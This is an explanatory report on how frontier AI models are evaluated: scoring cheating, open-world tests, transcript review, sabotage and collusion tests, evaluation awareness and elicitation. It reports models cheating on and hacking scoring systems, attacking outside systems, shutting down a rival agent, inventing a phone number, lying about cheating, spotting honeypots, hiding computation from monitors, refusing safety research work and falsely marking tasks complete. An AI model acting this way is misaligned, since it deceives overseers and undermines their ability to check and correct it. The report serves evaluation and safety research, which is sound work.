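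None of the rules shows whether the model could have solved the task without cheating. A model that cheats may be unable to solve the task, or it may have found a quicker way to the reward. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can therefore give false reassurance in a risk test, while counting them all as successes can raise a false alarm. Leaving them out may also bias the result, because models may cheat more often on particular kinds of task. It is best to close the loophole and run the task again, but the tester may not have time before release.

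In a hacking test, cheating can be evidence of ability, because a model that breaks into the scoring software has broken into a computer system. OpenAI's models did this on a much larger scale when they attacked Hugging Face. A tester should record such an attempt as both a failure on the assigned task and a possible hacking success.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is reasonable evidence about Sol's general level, but less direct than the measurement METR set out to make.

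METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks should let the suite measure more capable agents for a while, but they don't settle how to count cheating, which may become harder to detect as tasks get longer.

### Passing a test and doing useful work

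METR's software tasks are scored automatically, which makes it possible to run hundreds of them but restricts what they can cover. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents, few require the model to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity.

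His conclusion goes too far if it means that the trend comes only from METR's choice of tasks. The trend was similar on AISI's separate hacking tasks, where the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, compared with about 4.2 months on METR's. But AISI's tasks are also self-contained and have clear solutions, so his objection that real work is messier still applies.

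Code can pass every automatic test and still be so hard to maintain that a project's maintainers would reject it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, mention audits that check whether maintainers would accept solutions to SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. They consider these a partial remedy, because audits can correct an inflated score but can't show what a model would achieve with more money, time or help.

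METR compared models with people on a more open-ended problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It let six models spend up to $10,000 each on improving an already fast method. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR very roughly estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

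Models did worse when the task depended on choosing what was worth doing. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's earlier evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which took ten business days, had included a collection of such arguments and a version of the speedrun among its five tasks (METR, 2026).

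How much this matters depends on the danger. An attacker who obtains an administrator's password has succeeded even if the attack code is untidy, so passing an automatically scored test on a cyber range is close to doing the real harm. A pass is much weaker evidence for automated AI research, because researchers also have to choose good questions and recognise which results deserve further work. Testers therefore need expert judges most for AI research, even though experts are slow and may disagree.

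### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations, which give up automatic scoring almost entirely. An agent attempts one task, or a handful, that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting with live services and users. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, and researchers study the agent's logs closely instead of relying on an average score. An evaluation doesn't need all of these features. Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, even though it ran in a sandbox.

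In their own first test, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork (including a privacy policy, security certificates and Apple's review forms) than in the programming. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

People had to step in five times: four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent had lost track of login details the researchers had given it earlier. An automatic test might have counted any of the five as a failure. It would also have missed that the agent made up a telephone number when a form required one, which the researchers found in the logs. The agent had earlier asked for help when it couldn't find the login details, so that behaviour would have been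 a poor guide to what it did with the form.

The test also shows that real-world approval can be a weak measure of quality. Apple accepted the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had formatting errors.

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. This doesn't cast doubt on the agent's success, but it may have influenced the agent to invent the telephone number.

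### Realism and repeatability

The app test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. The C compiler cost about $20,000. At these prices, developers can't repeat each task hundreds of times, and with only one or two runs, chance can easily outweigh the difference between two models. Live services also change, and a solution that an earlier agent had to find for itself may later appear online.

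Cyber ranges are much easier to repeat once they exist. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, which is small compared with the cost of five months of construction. Testers can give each model the same network and record every action. This control makes the test less realistic, and a range can quickly stop being useful if models begin to solve it in every run.

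A developer deciding on a release needs both kinds of test, for different purposes. If a model succeeds once in a real setting, even after several attempts and with some human help, that is good evidence that the task is possible. But a single failure is weak evidence that it is impossible, so an open-world evaluation is a poor way to rule out a capability. To compare models or estimate how often an attack would succeed, the developer needs repeated runs under fixed conditions.

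Safety also limits the choice of test. Testers can run the attack itself on a range and use open-world evaluations for harmless parts of the same operation, such as setting up accounts or dealing with strangers. Neither test measures whether the model could combine the parts, so testers have to judge that themselves.

Some tests fall between short tasks and whole operations. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models work alone for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Such a test can measure performance on very long tasks while keeping conditions fixed, though rebuilding a known program requires less judgement than deciding what to build.

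### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what an agent did in a run, including its written reasoning when that is available. Testers need it because the same score can have very different causes. They can sort unsuccessful or suspicious runs into five groups, starting with faults in the test itself:

| What happened | Signs in the transcript | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
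| Broken task | A necessary file or service is missing, or the agent has access it should not have | Repair the task and repeat every affected run |
| Refusal | The agent declines, or stops early and offers a harmless alternative | Repeat the test with a version that does not refuse |
| Cheating | The agent looks up the solution, attacks the scoring software or breaks a rule | Report the score under more than one rule, close the loophole and repeat |
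| Near miss | The approach works, but the agent misplaces a password, makes a small error or runs out of budget | Allow more attempts or a larger budget, and treat the result as a warning |
| True failure | The task works and the agent has ample budget, but it never finds a workable approach | Count it as evidence that the agent lacks the ability |

Suppose an agent passes 6 of 20 runs, a success rate of 30%. The transcripts show that it cheated in one of the passes. Of the 14 failures, three came from a broken task, five were refusals, four were near misses and two were true failures. Without the refusals and the runs on the broken task, 12 runs remain, and the agent succeeded honestly in five of them, or 42%. If a larger budget turned all four near misses into successes, the rate would be 75%. A developer who saw only the 30% would underestimate the danger.

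Testers should read successful runs as well as failures, because cheating often looks like success in the scores. A fault in the environment, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, can also look like success. A broken task can also lead a model to cheat. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that during one evaluation that was accidentally impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

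The transcripts of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for people to read in full. AISI uses another model to flag suspicious runs and has people review transcripts by hand. It also measured how many known cases of cheating the monitor missed, and every tester who uses such a monitor should do the same. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating runs and raises no false alarms, eight flagged runs in 100 suggest that about ten involved cheating.

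Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat in some runs, and when AISI asked about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and believes no undetected cheating has inflated them. Outsiders can't easily check this without the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing logs and released their own for the app test. Publishing transcripts of successful attacks on a hardened network could teach attackers new methods, so developers and testers would have to show those transcripts to independent reviewers in private.

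## Testing for properties with no track record

People have broken into computer networks for decades, so the designers of a cyber range know what a successful attack looks like. Testers have much less evidence to draw on when they ask whether a model would copy itself to another computer, sabotage research or hide a goal from its developer, because these things have rarely or never happened outside experiments. If a test finds nothing, either the model lacks the property or the test can't detect it, and testers have few known cases to check the test against.

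### Five properties and their parts

Testers split each property into parts that they can measure separately.

| Property | Working definition | Parts to test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Making a working copy of itself on another computer without human help | Leaving its environment, obtaining computing power, installing the copy, keeping it running |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in | Knowing that it is a model, telling a test from real use, understanding how people monitor it |
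| Sabotage of research | Deliberately damaging research that it is supposed to help with | Willingness to do it, skill at doing it unnoticed |
| Collusion | Copies of a model, or related models, helping one another against their operators' wishes | Opportunity, ability to communicate unnoticed, willingness to cover up for another copy |
| Concealed goals | Pursuing an aim the developer did not intend, and hiding it | Having the aim, acting on it in many situations, avoiding discovery |

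Testers can look for self-replication and situational awareness mainly with capability tests. For sabotage, collusion and concealed goals, they also need propensity tests.

### Self-replication and situational awareness

*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, gives a model a command line in a controlled environment. It grades the model on two scales, one for copying itself and one for making the copy persist. In the results from September 2025, eight models attempted five tasks each and succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts (65%). No model got above level 2 on either scale. The models' overall scores ranged from 7.58 to 52.76.

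A model that does well on such tasks could still fail in the outside world, where it would have to find a computer powerful enough to run it and keep the computer's owner from noticing. Failure would therefore be more informative than success. The results also predate the Hugging Face attack, which is a real case of one part of self-replication but doesn't show that a model can keep a copy of itself running.

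In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested situational awareness by checking whether models could tell a test from real use. They took records of their coworkers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had models do similar tasks in a simulation. They then showed a model one real record and one simulated record and asked which was more likely to come from a test. In a second version, they loaded a single record as if the model had just produced it, and asked whether it came from a test.

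On everyday tasks, the models could hardly tell the difference. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They did much better when the simulated task offered an opportunity for sabotage. In explaining their choices, they often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive, which is a sensible clue. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones show more signs of recognising tests.

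### Sabotage of research

Souly and colleagues went on to test whether models would sabotage safety research. They cast each model as a research assistant inside an AI company and asked it to help monitor, change or improve a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the results of the commands that the tested model ran. The scenarios varied in four ways:

- the purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's tendency to protect itself or improving its mathematics;
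- the kind of work, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor;
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one;
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

An automatic grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People read a sample of the flagged runs and judged every one to be a false alarm, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for choosing a weaker approach. The researchers therefore found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or the early Opus 4.5. However, without true cases, they found it hard to adjust the grader, and the study can't show how many true cases the grader would miss.

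Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. They objected, for example, that a model's self-preservation could be worth keeping in some circumstances, or that they shouldn't take part in their own training. The purpose of the research influenced refusals most, and the prospect that it would change the model doing the work made no overall difference. When the models worked alone, they often marked a task as complete without attempting it. An open refusal is less dangerous than hidden sabotage because people can see it, but it leaves the tester without evidence of how the model would have done the work.

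Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the simulations. It declined to help one of the researchers format the descriptions of the test scenarios because the work was for research on deception. This suggests that at least some of the refusals in the test reflect how the model behaves in real use.

For newer models, Anthropic has tested the skill sabotage would require. In SHADE-Arena, testers instruct a model to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. According to the company's February 2026 risk report, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would almost certainly be caught.

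That conclusion is reasonable for a plan that needs many successes. If each attempt succeeds 18% of the time, the chance of three successes in a row is about 0.6%. The conclusion is less reassuring for a plan that needs only one success. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no human results for comparison and did not train the model to do well at the test, so the 18% may be too low. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found stronger covert abilities in Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, but judged that they did not invalidate its safety argument.

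### Collusion between copies

Collusion matters to testers because they use models to grade other models. Anthropic trained and tested Opus 4.6 with extensive help from Claude models, which could in principle have covered up for it. To check for this, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random, and found few important cases that the automatic graders had missed. They also set up situations where a misaligned model, acting as a monitor, might overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Opus 4.6 did nothing concerning in these, but the samples were small, and another Claude model did most of the grading.

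A related test measured whether models favoured their own work when they knew they were grading it. Sonnet 4.5 did so modestly, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference. The Opus results rule out only one simple way a grader might become too lenient. A model could grade its own work fairly and still hide evidence when the stakes were higher.

Testers can now study real behaviour in more recent models. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models coordinated their cheating in training. In contrast, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent, and Anthropic also saw behaviour that made another agent's evaluation worse. Whether copies cooperate may depend on what each gains,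 so a test for collusion should include situations in which they would gain by cooperating.

### Concealed goals

Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of misaligned goal. A *coherent* goal would influence the model across many different situations, giving testers many chances to notice it, but the model would try to hide it. A *context-dependent* goal would appear only in a narrow set of situations, and the model would neither pursue nor hide it elsewhere. It may be easy to see in the right situation, but testers might never try that situation.

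For Opus 4.6, Anthropic combined simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings. It found no evidence of a dangerous coherent goal and ruled one out "with high but not perfect confidence". It assumed rare, context-dependent problems might remain. Vending-Bench 2, a test not meant to measure alignment, had turned up mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have predicted from its main assessment.

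Anthropic also checked whether the model could plan in secret. Models often leave important facts out of their written reasoning, so a monitor that reads it can miss them. In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's reasoning about mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its results did not get worse. This is good evidence that the wording did not contain a hidden code, at least in mathematics. But the model did slightly better when researchers gave it meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, in place of reasoning. It can therefore do some useful computation that nobody can read, although Anthropic thinks this is far too limited for complicated plans.

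### How much a clean result is worth

In July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research made an argument about assessment reliability, the chance that an assessment would catch a model that really is misaligned. The value of a clean result depends on it. Let *p* be the probability of misalignment before the test, *d* the assessment reliability and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that the test flags a harmless model. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives the probability of misalignment as

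*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned (a prior of 5%) and a test has a false-alarm rate of 10%, 855 of the 950 harmless models pass. If the test catches half of the misaligned models, the other 25 also pass, so 25 of the 880 models that pass are misaligned, or 2.8%. If it catches 95%, an average of 2.5 misaligned models pass, and the share falls to 0.3%.

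| Assessment reliability | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | Chance of misalignment after an alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 70% | 1.7% | 27% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 33% |

If the test flags only 10% of misaligned models, it is worthless, because it flags harmless models just as often. If misaligned models behaved so carefully during testing that none were flagged, a clean result would even be misleading, because it would raise the probability that a model is misaligned from 5% to 5.5%.

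Testers do not know the assessment reliability of a real battery, and averaging over the possible values does not solve the problem. Suppose a tester thinks the test is equally likely to catch 95% of misaligned models or only 10%. After a clean result, the probability that the model is misaligned is 2.7%, almost the same as for a test known to catch half. Most of that remaining risk comes from the possibility that the test catches only 10%.

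Running more tests helps only if they don't all miss the same misaligned models. With two independent tests that each catch half of the misaligned models, two clean results reduce the probability that a model is misaligned from 5% to 1.6%. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds no reassurance. Even a very good test leaves a probability of 0.3%, which is above the roughly 0.1% at which restricting the model became the better choice in the earlier example of release costs.

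METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic about this quantity when it reviewed the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undiscovered. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". A reviewer can doubt an assessment and still accept its conclusion if there are other reasons to think the risk is low.

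### Where the prior comes from

The 5% prior in the example is arbitrary. For a real model, a developer has to justify the prior with other evidence. Anthropic's main argument is that people have used its earlier models widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of a coherent misaligned goal. Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor in training and ability, so Anthropic expected it to be similar in this respect. The company acknowledges that this argument doesn't extend to every future model. It also wouldn't apply to a model that waited many months before acting, or to one that someone had deliberately tampered with during training.

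Anthropic also argues that its training gives models little reason to seek power. To check this, it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage power-seeking or wide influence on the world. No environment scored above 18, though the model failed to rate a few. This was a quick way to review a lot of material, but it relied on the judgement of a closely related model.

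A clean record in real use also depends on how well people have searched it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, including the fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

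The four cases made Anthropic less certain about how its models behave. In September, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This means the company had less reason to assume a very small *p* in the formula.

### Positive controls and auditing games

A tester can estimate assessment reliability with positive controls, which are models known to have the property. Since nature supplies few such models, researchers make them by training a model to misbehave or instructing it to do so. In an auditing game, investigators have to discover what is wrong with the model without knowing in advance. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes four sets of exercises:

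| Model | How researchers made it misbehave | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Trained it to have a hidden objective and not to confess | Human investigators found the problem and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gave it instructions to show odd behaviours | An automated auditor found 7 of 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Used realistic variants of Anthropic's normal training | The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than ordinary versions |
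| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained them to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it | A person working with an automated auditor found all three and cleared two harmless models |

These results are encouraging, particularly for the Sonnet 4 models, whose training was close to a real process. A brief human review also found serious deception in all four. But it found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four ordinary models used for comparison, so an investigator who checked only whether concerning behaviour was present would have flagged all eight. Anthropic attributes the comparison models' behaviour to the way it had trained them.

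One of the three behaviours that the automated auditor missed was passive underperformance on research, which looks much like a lack of skill. This is the most worrying failure in the table because sabotage could take that form. Combining all the exercises into one detection rate would hide this weakness.

The samples are also small. Finding 7 of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the true detection rate. Across that range, with the 5% prior and 10% false-alarm rate from before, a clean result would leave a 0.4% to 3.7% probability of misalignment. Finding three of three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. Two harmless models are far too few to show that false alarms are rare.

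More exercises would narrow these ranges, but the artificial cases may still differ from a real one. Anthropic's researchers made only the Haiku 3.5 model especially hard to expose, and all the models were less capable than Opus 4.6. The company has since improved its methods but has not repeated all the exercises with its newest tools or models. A more capable model might hide a goal better than any of the controls did. A miss is therefore more informative than a success, because a method that overlooks an easy case will probably overlook harder ones.

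The difficulty of making these controls is some evidence about the danger. Researchers had to use heavy-handed training to give the Haiku model a coherent hidden objective, and without further intensive training it readily confessed. Other models they had trained to lie about certain subjects admitted it when pressed. Anthropic infers that small departures from its normal training are unlikely to produce a model with a well-hidden goal. This supports a lower prior probability of such a model, but gives little evidence about how reliably testers would detect one.

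### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness could make a battery much less reliable, because a misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions, in its answers or written reasoning, that it might be in a test. In an experimental OpenAI training run from September 2025, this rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

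In the sabotage scenarios run by Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence that it was unaware, because the researchers could not read its reasoning and it wrote little text when it used tools. Mentioning a test also doesn't show that a model was convinced it was in one, since the models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

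The count also depends on how the tester scores retries. The model that plays the user can go back to an earlier point and try again if the tested model becomes suspicious, so one run may contain several versions of the conversation. Suppose the tested model voices suspicion in two of four versions, but not in the last. The run scores 0 if the tester counts only the last version, 1 if suspicion in any version is enough, and 0.5 if the tester averages them. Reporting only the score for the last version would make the model look less aware than it was. Souly and colleagues record all three scores.

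Models may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator model examine the model's internal activity and a judge model score what it found. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

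cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is justified, because 43% could mean very different things. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test and never does when it does suspect one. If it suspects 43% of the tests at random, testers will still see misbehaviour in 5.7% of them. But if it suspects precisely those tests that would tempt it to misbehave, they will see none.

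Telling a model that it is in a test can show how much that knowledge changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a situation that tempts a model to misbehave, in this case by taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

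The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but other results in the same post point in a similar direction. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable honeypots. If so, its lower honeypot score is falsely reassuring.

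Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that mistakes a real network for a simulated one may do things it would avoid if it knew the network was real. Such conduct is dangerous but is poor evidence of a concealed goal. To correct a test score for awareness, a tester therefore has to know how often awareness occurs and whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

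Anthropic has become more cautious about evaluation awareness. In February 2026, it described this as the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, but considered the risk adequately managed. In Opus 4.6, awareness had a moderate effect, mainly on whether the model cooperated with harmful requests. By August, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thought models might recognise tests more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers believed. Combined with deception, this could lead a model to underperform on purpose.

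### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source testing program that sometimes produced suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. They studied the requests that Claude Code sends and built a simulation with the same tools and a similar way of handling long conversations. When Sonnet 4.5 compared this simulation with Petri's, it judged the new one less like a test 74% of the time.

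This solved much of the problem with the surroundings, but the task itself can also reveal that the model is being tested. A model may rarely receive a real request to alter its successor's values, so it has good reason to be suspicious when it gets one. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use, because its conduct in the test would still be a fair guide to its conduct outside. This argument works only if developers actually give models such tasks and those tasks resemble the ones in the test.

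In many of its tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the real Claude Code instructions and tools, and a filter that rejected unrealistic messages and tool results. It based some scenarios on important work that people at the company had given Claude, but used only paragraph-length descriptions. According to Business Standard, recent system cards describe scenarios that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure. These scenarios are probably more convincing, but a transcript records a situation that has already occurred, and some of the most dangerous opportunities may arise only when models have more freedom than they do now.

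Testers can avoid artificial scenarios by watching what models do in real work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reviewed how its own staff used the model and, for the first time, also studied conversations from a trial outside the company, with users' consent. Real work may present few opportunities for serious harm, though, and a model that knows about the monitoring could still adjust its behaviour.

### Evidence from inside the model

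Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity directly. They can use a technique called steering, which involves finding a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as being in a test, and suppressing or strengthening it while the model works. Anthropic ran most of its important tests of Opus 4.6 both with and without steering meant to stop the model from believing it was in a test. If the model behaves equally well both ways, its good behavior is less likely to depend on that belief.

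The comparison may mislead if researchers have found only one of several ways the model represents a test, because the model may still recognise the test after they suppress that one. Steering can also disturb other processing in the model, so a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily show what the model would do if it were unaware of the test. A positive control would help here too. Researchers could train a model to behave well only when it recognises a test, then check whether steering makes it misbehave.

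Interpretability researchers also spent several weeks of working time looking for anything suspicious in Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks they would probably have found a coherent misaligned goal that was active in many situations, but it doesn't expect the same methods to find one that was active only in situations they didn't study. Interpretability findings therefore still depend on choosing the right scenarios.

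Each method has gaps, so developers combine them. Help Net Security reports that for Fable and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside tests and interpretability. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives four arguments that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. One is the alignment assessment, and the others concern experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, and the training of the models in question.

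Outsiders have only partly checked this reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say it redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions. Such a review can find weak reasoning but can't measure how many misaligned models the tests would miss.

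thezvi notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the greater abilities of Mythos 5.2 weakened the argument from the alignment assessment. The company left its overall conclusion unchanged because it considered the other arguments sufficient. thezvi broadly agrees for this model, but worries about Anthropic's practice of assessing each release by how it differs from the last. Each change may look too small to matter, and the company could go on repeating an argument after it has stopped being convincing.

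## Drawing out a model's full ability

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails might pass with different instructions, better tools or more computing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The model exploited 5% of them in the original test. After other researchers built better software around it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

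To rule out a danger, a developer needs to draw out close to the full ability that an attacker could get from the model. That includes ability drawn out with techniques that people invent after the model's release, as they did for GPT-3.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved models as much as five to 20 times more training compute would have. Under the protocol, researchers choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They guard against data leakage, such as tuning a prompt on the tasks used for the final score. They also fix gross failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and record the techniques that did not help.

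### The version of the model

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal during testing can hide what a model is able to do. Developers can avoid this by switching off the safety classifiers and testing a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse. This makes sense even if the attacker is an amateur who could only use the public version, because the UK AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

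Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack, so developers have to control access to it. They also recommend letting testers read the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

If a tester has used the wrong version, the transcripts usually contain refusals. But a model trained not to refuse can still do the work badly, perhaps because the training removed only explicit refusals. A tester can look for this by comparing the model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

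### Prompts, tools and scaffold

Changing a prompt takes little work, and the information it contains about the task can greatly affect the model's performance. In *RangeFactory* (2026), agents had to break into three machines in a simulated network, one after another. The model Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 15.4% of runs with the least information about the task, 20.1% with somewhat more and 55.7% with the most. Even with the most information, the agents received no ready-made attack or instructions for one. The 55.7% figure may still understate the model's ability, because each run had a limit of one hour and 300 turns, and the researchers counted refusals and runs that hit the limit as failures. How much information to provide depends on the threat model, since a former employee knows more about a network than a stranger does.

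Tools and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts) take more work. METR (2024) recommended that a model at least be able to reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can process at once). METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", but more recent results strongly support the part about long tasks.

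The clearest case involves a harmless benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue.

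The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, so the fairest comparison is between scores in the same row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the better harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at the maximum setting. The better harness was also cheaper to run, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 for the maximum setting. A good scaffold can therefore save testers money on each run, though it can take engineering time to build.

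OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also lost the oldest messages. When the harness retained its reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

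ARC Prize will continue to report scores from both harnesses, because the Standard one treats all developers' models alike. In a risk test, the higher score matters more, since an attacker with access to the model can probably use the same features. Testers can often spot a poor scaffold in the transcripts, where the model keeps rediscovering facts or forgets its plan.

### Number of attempts

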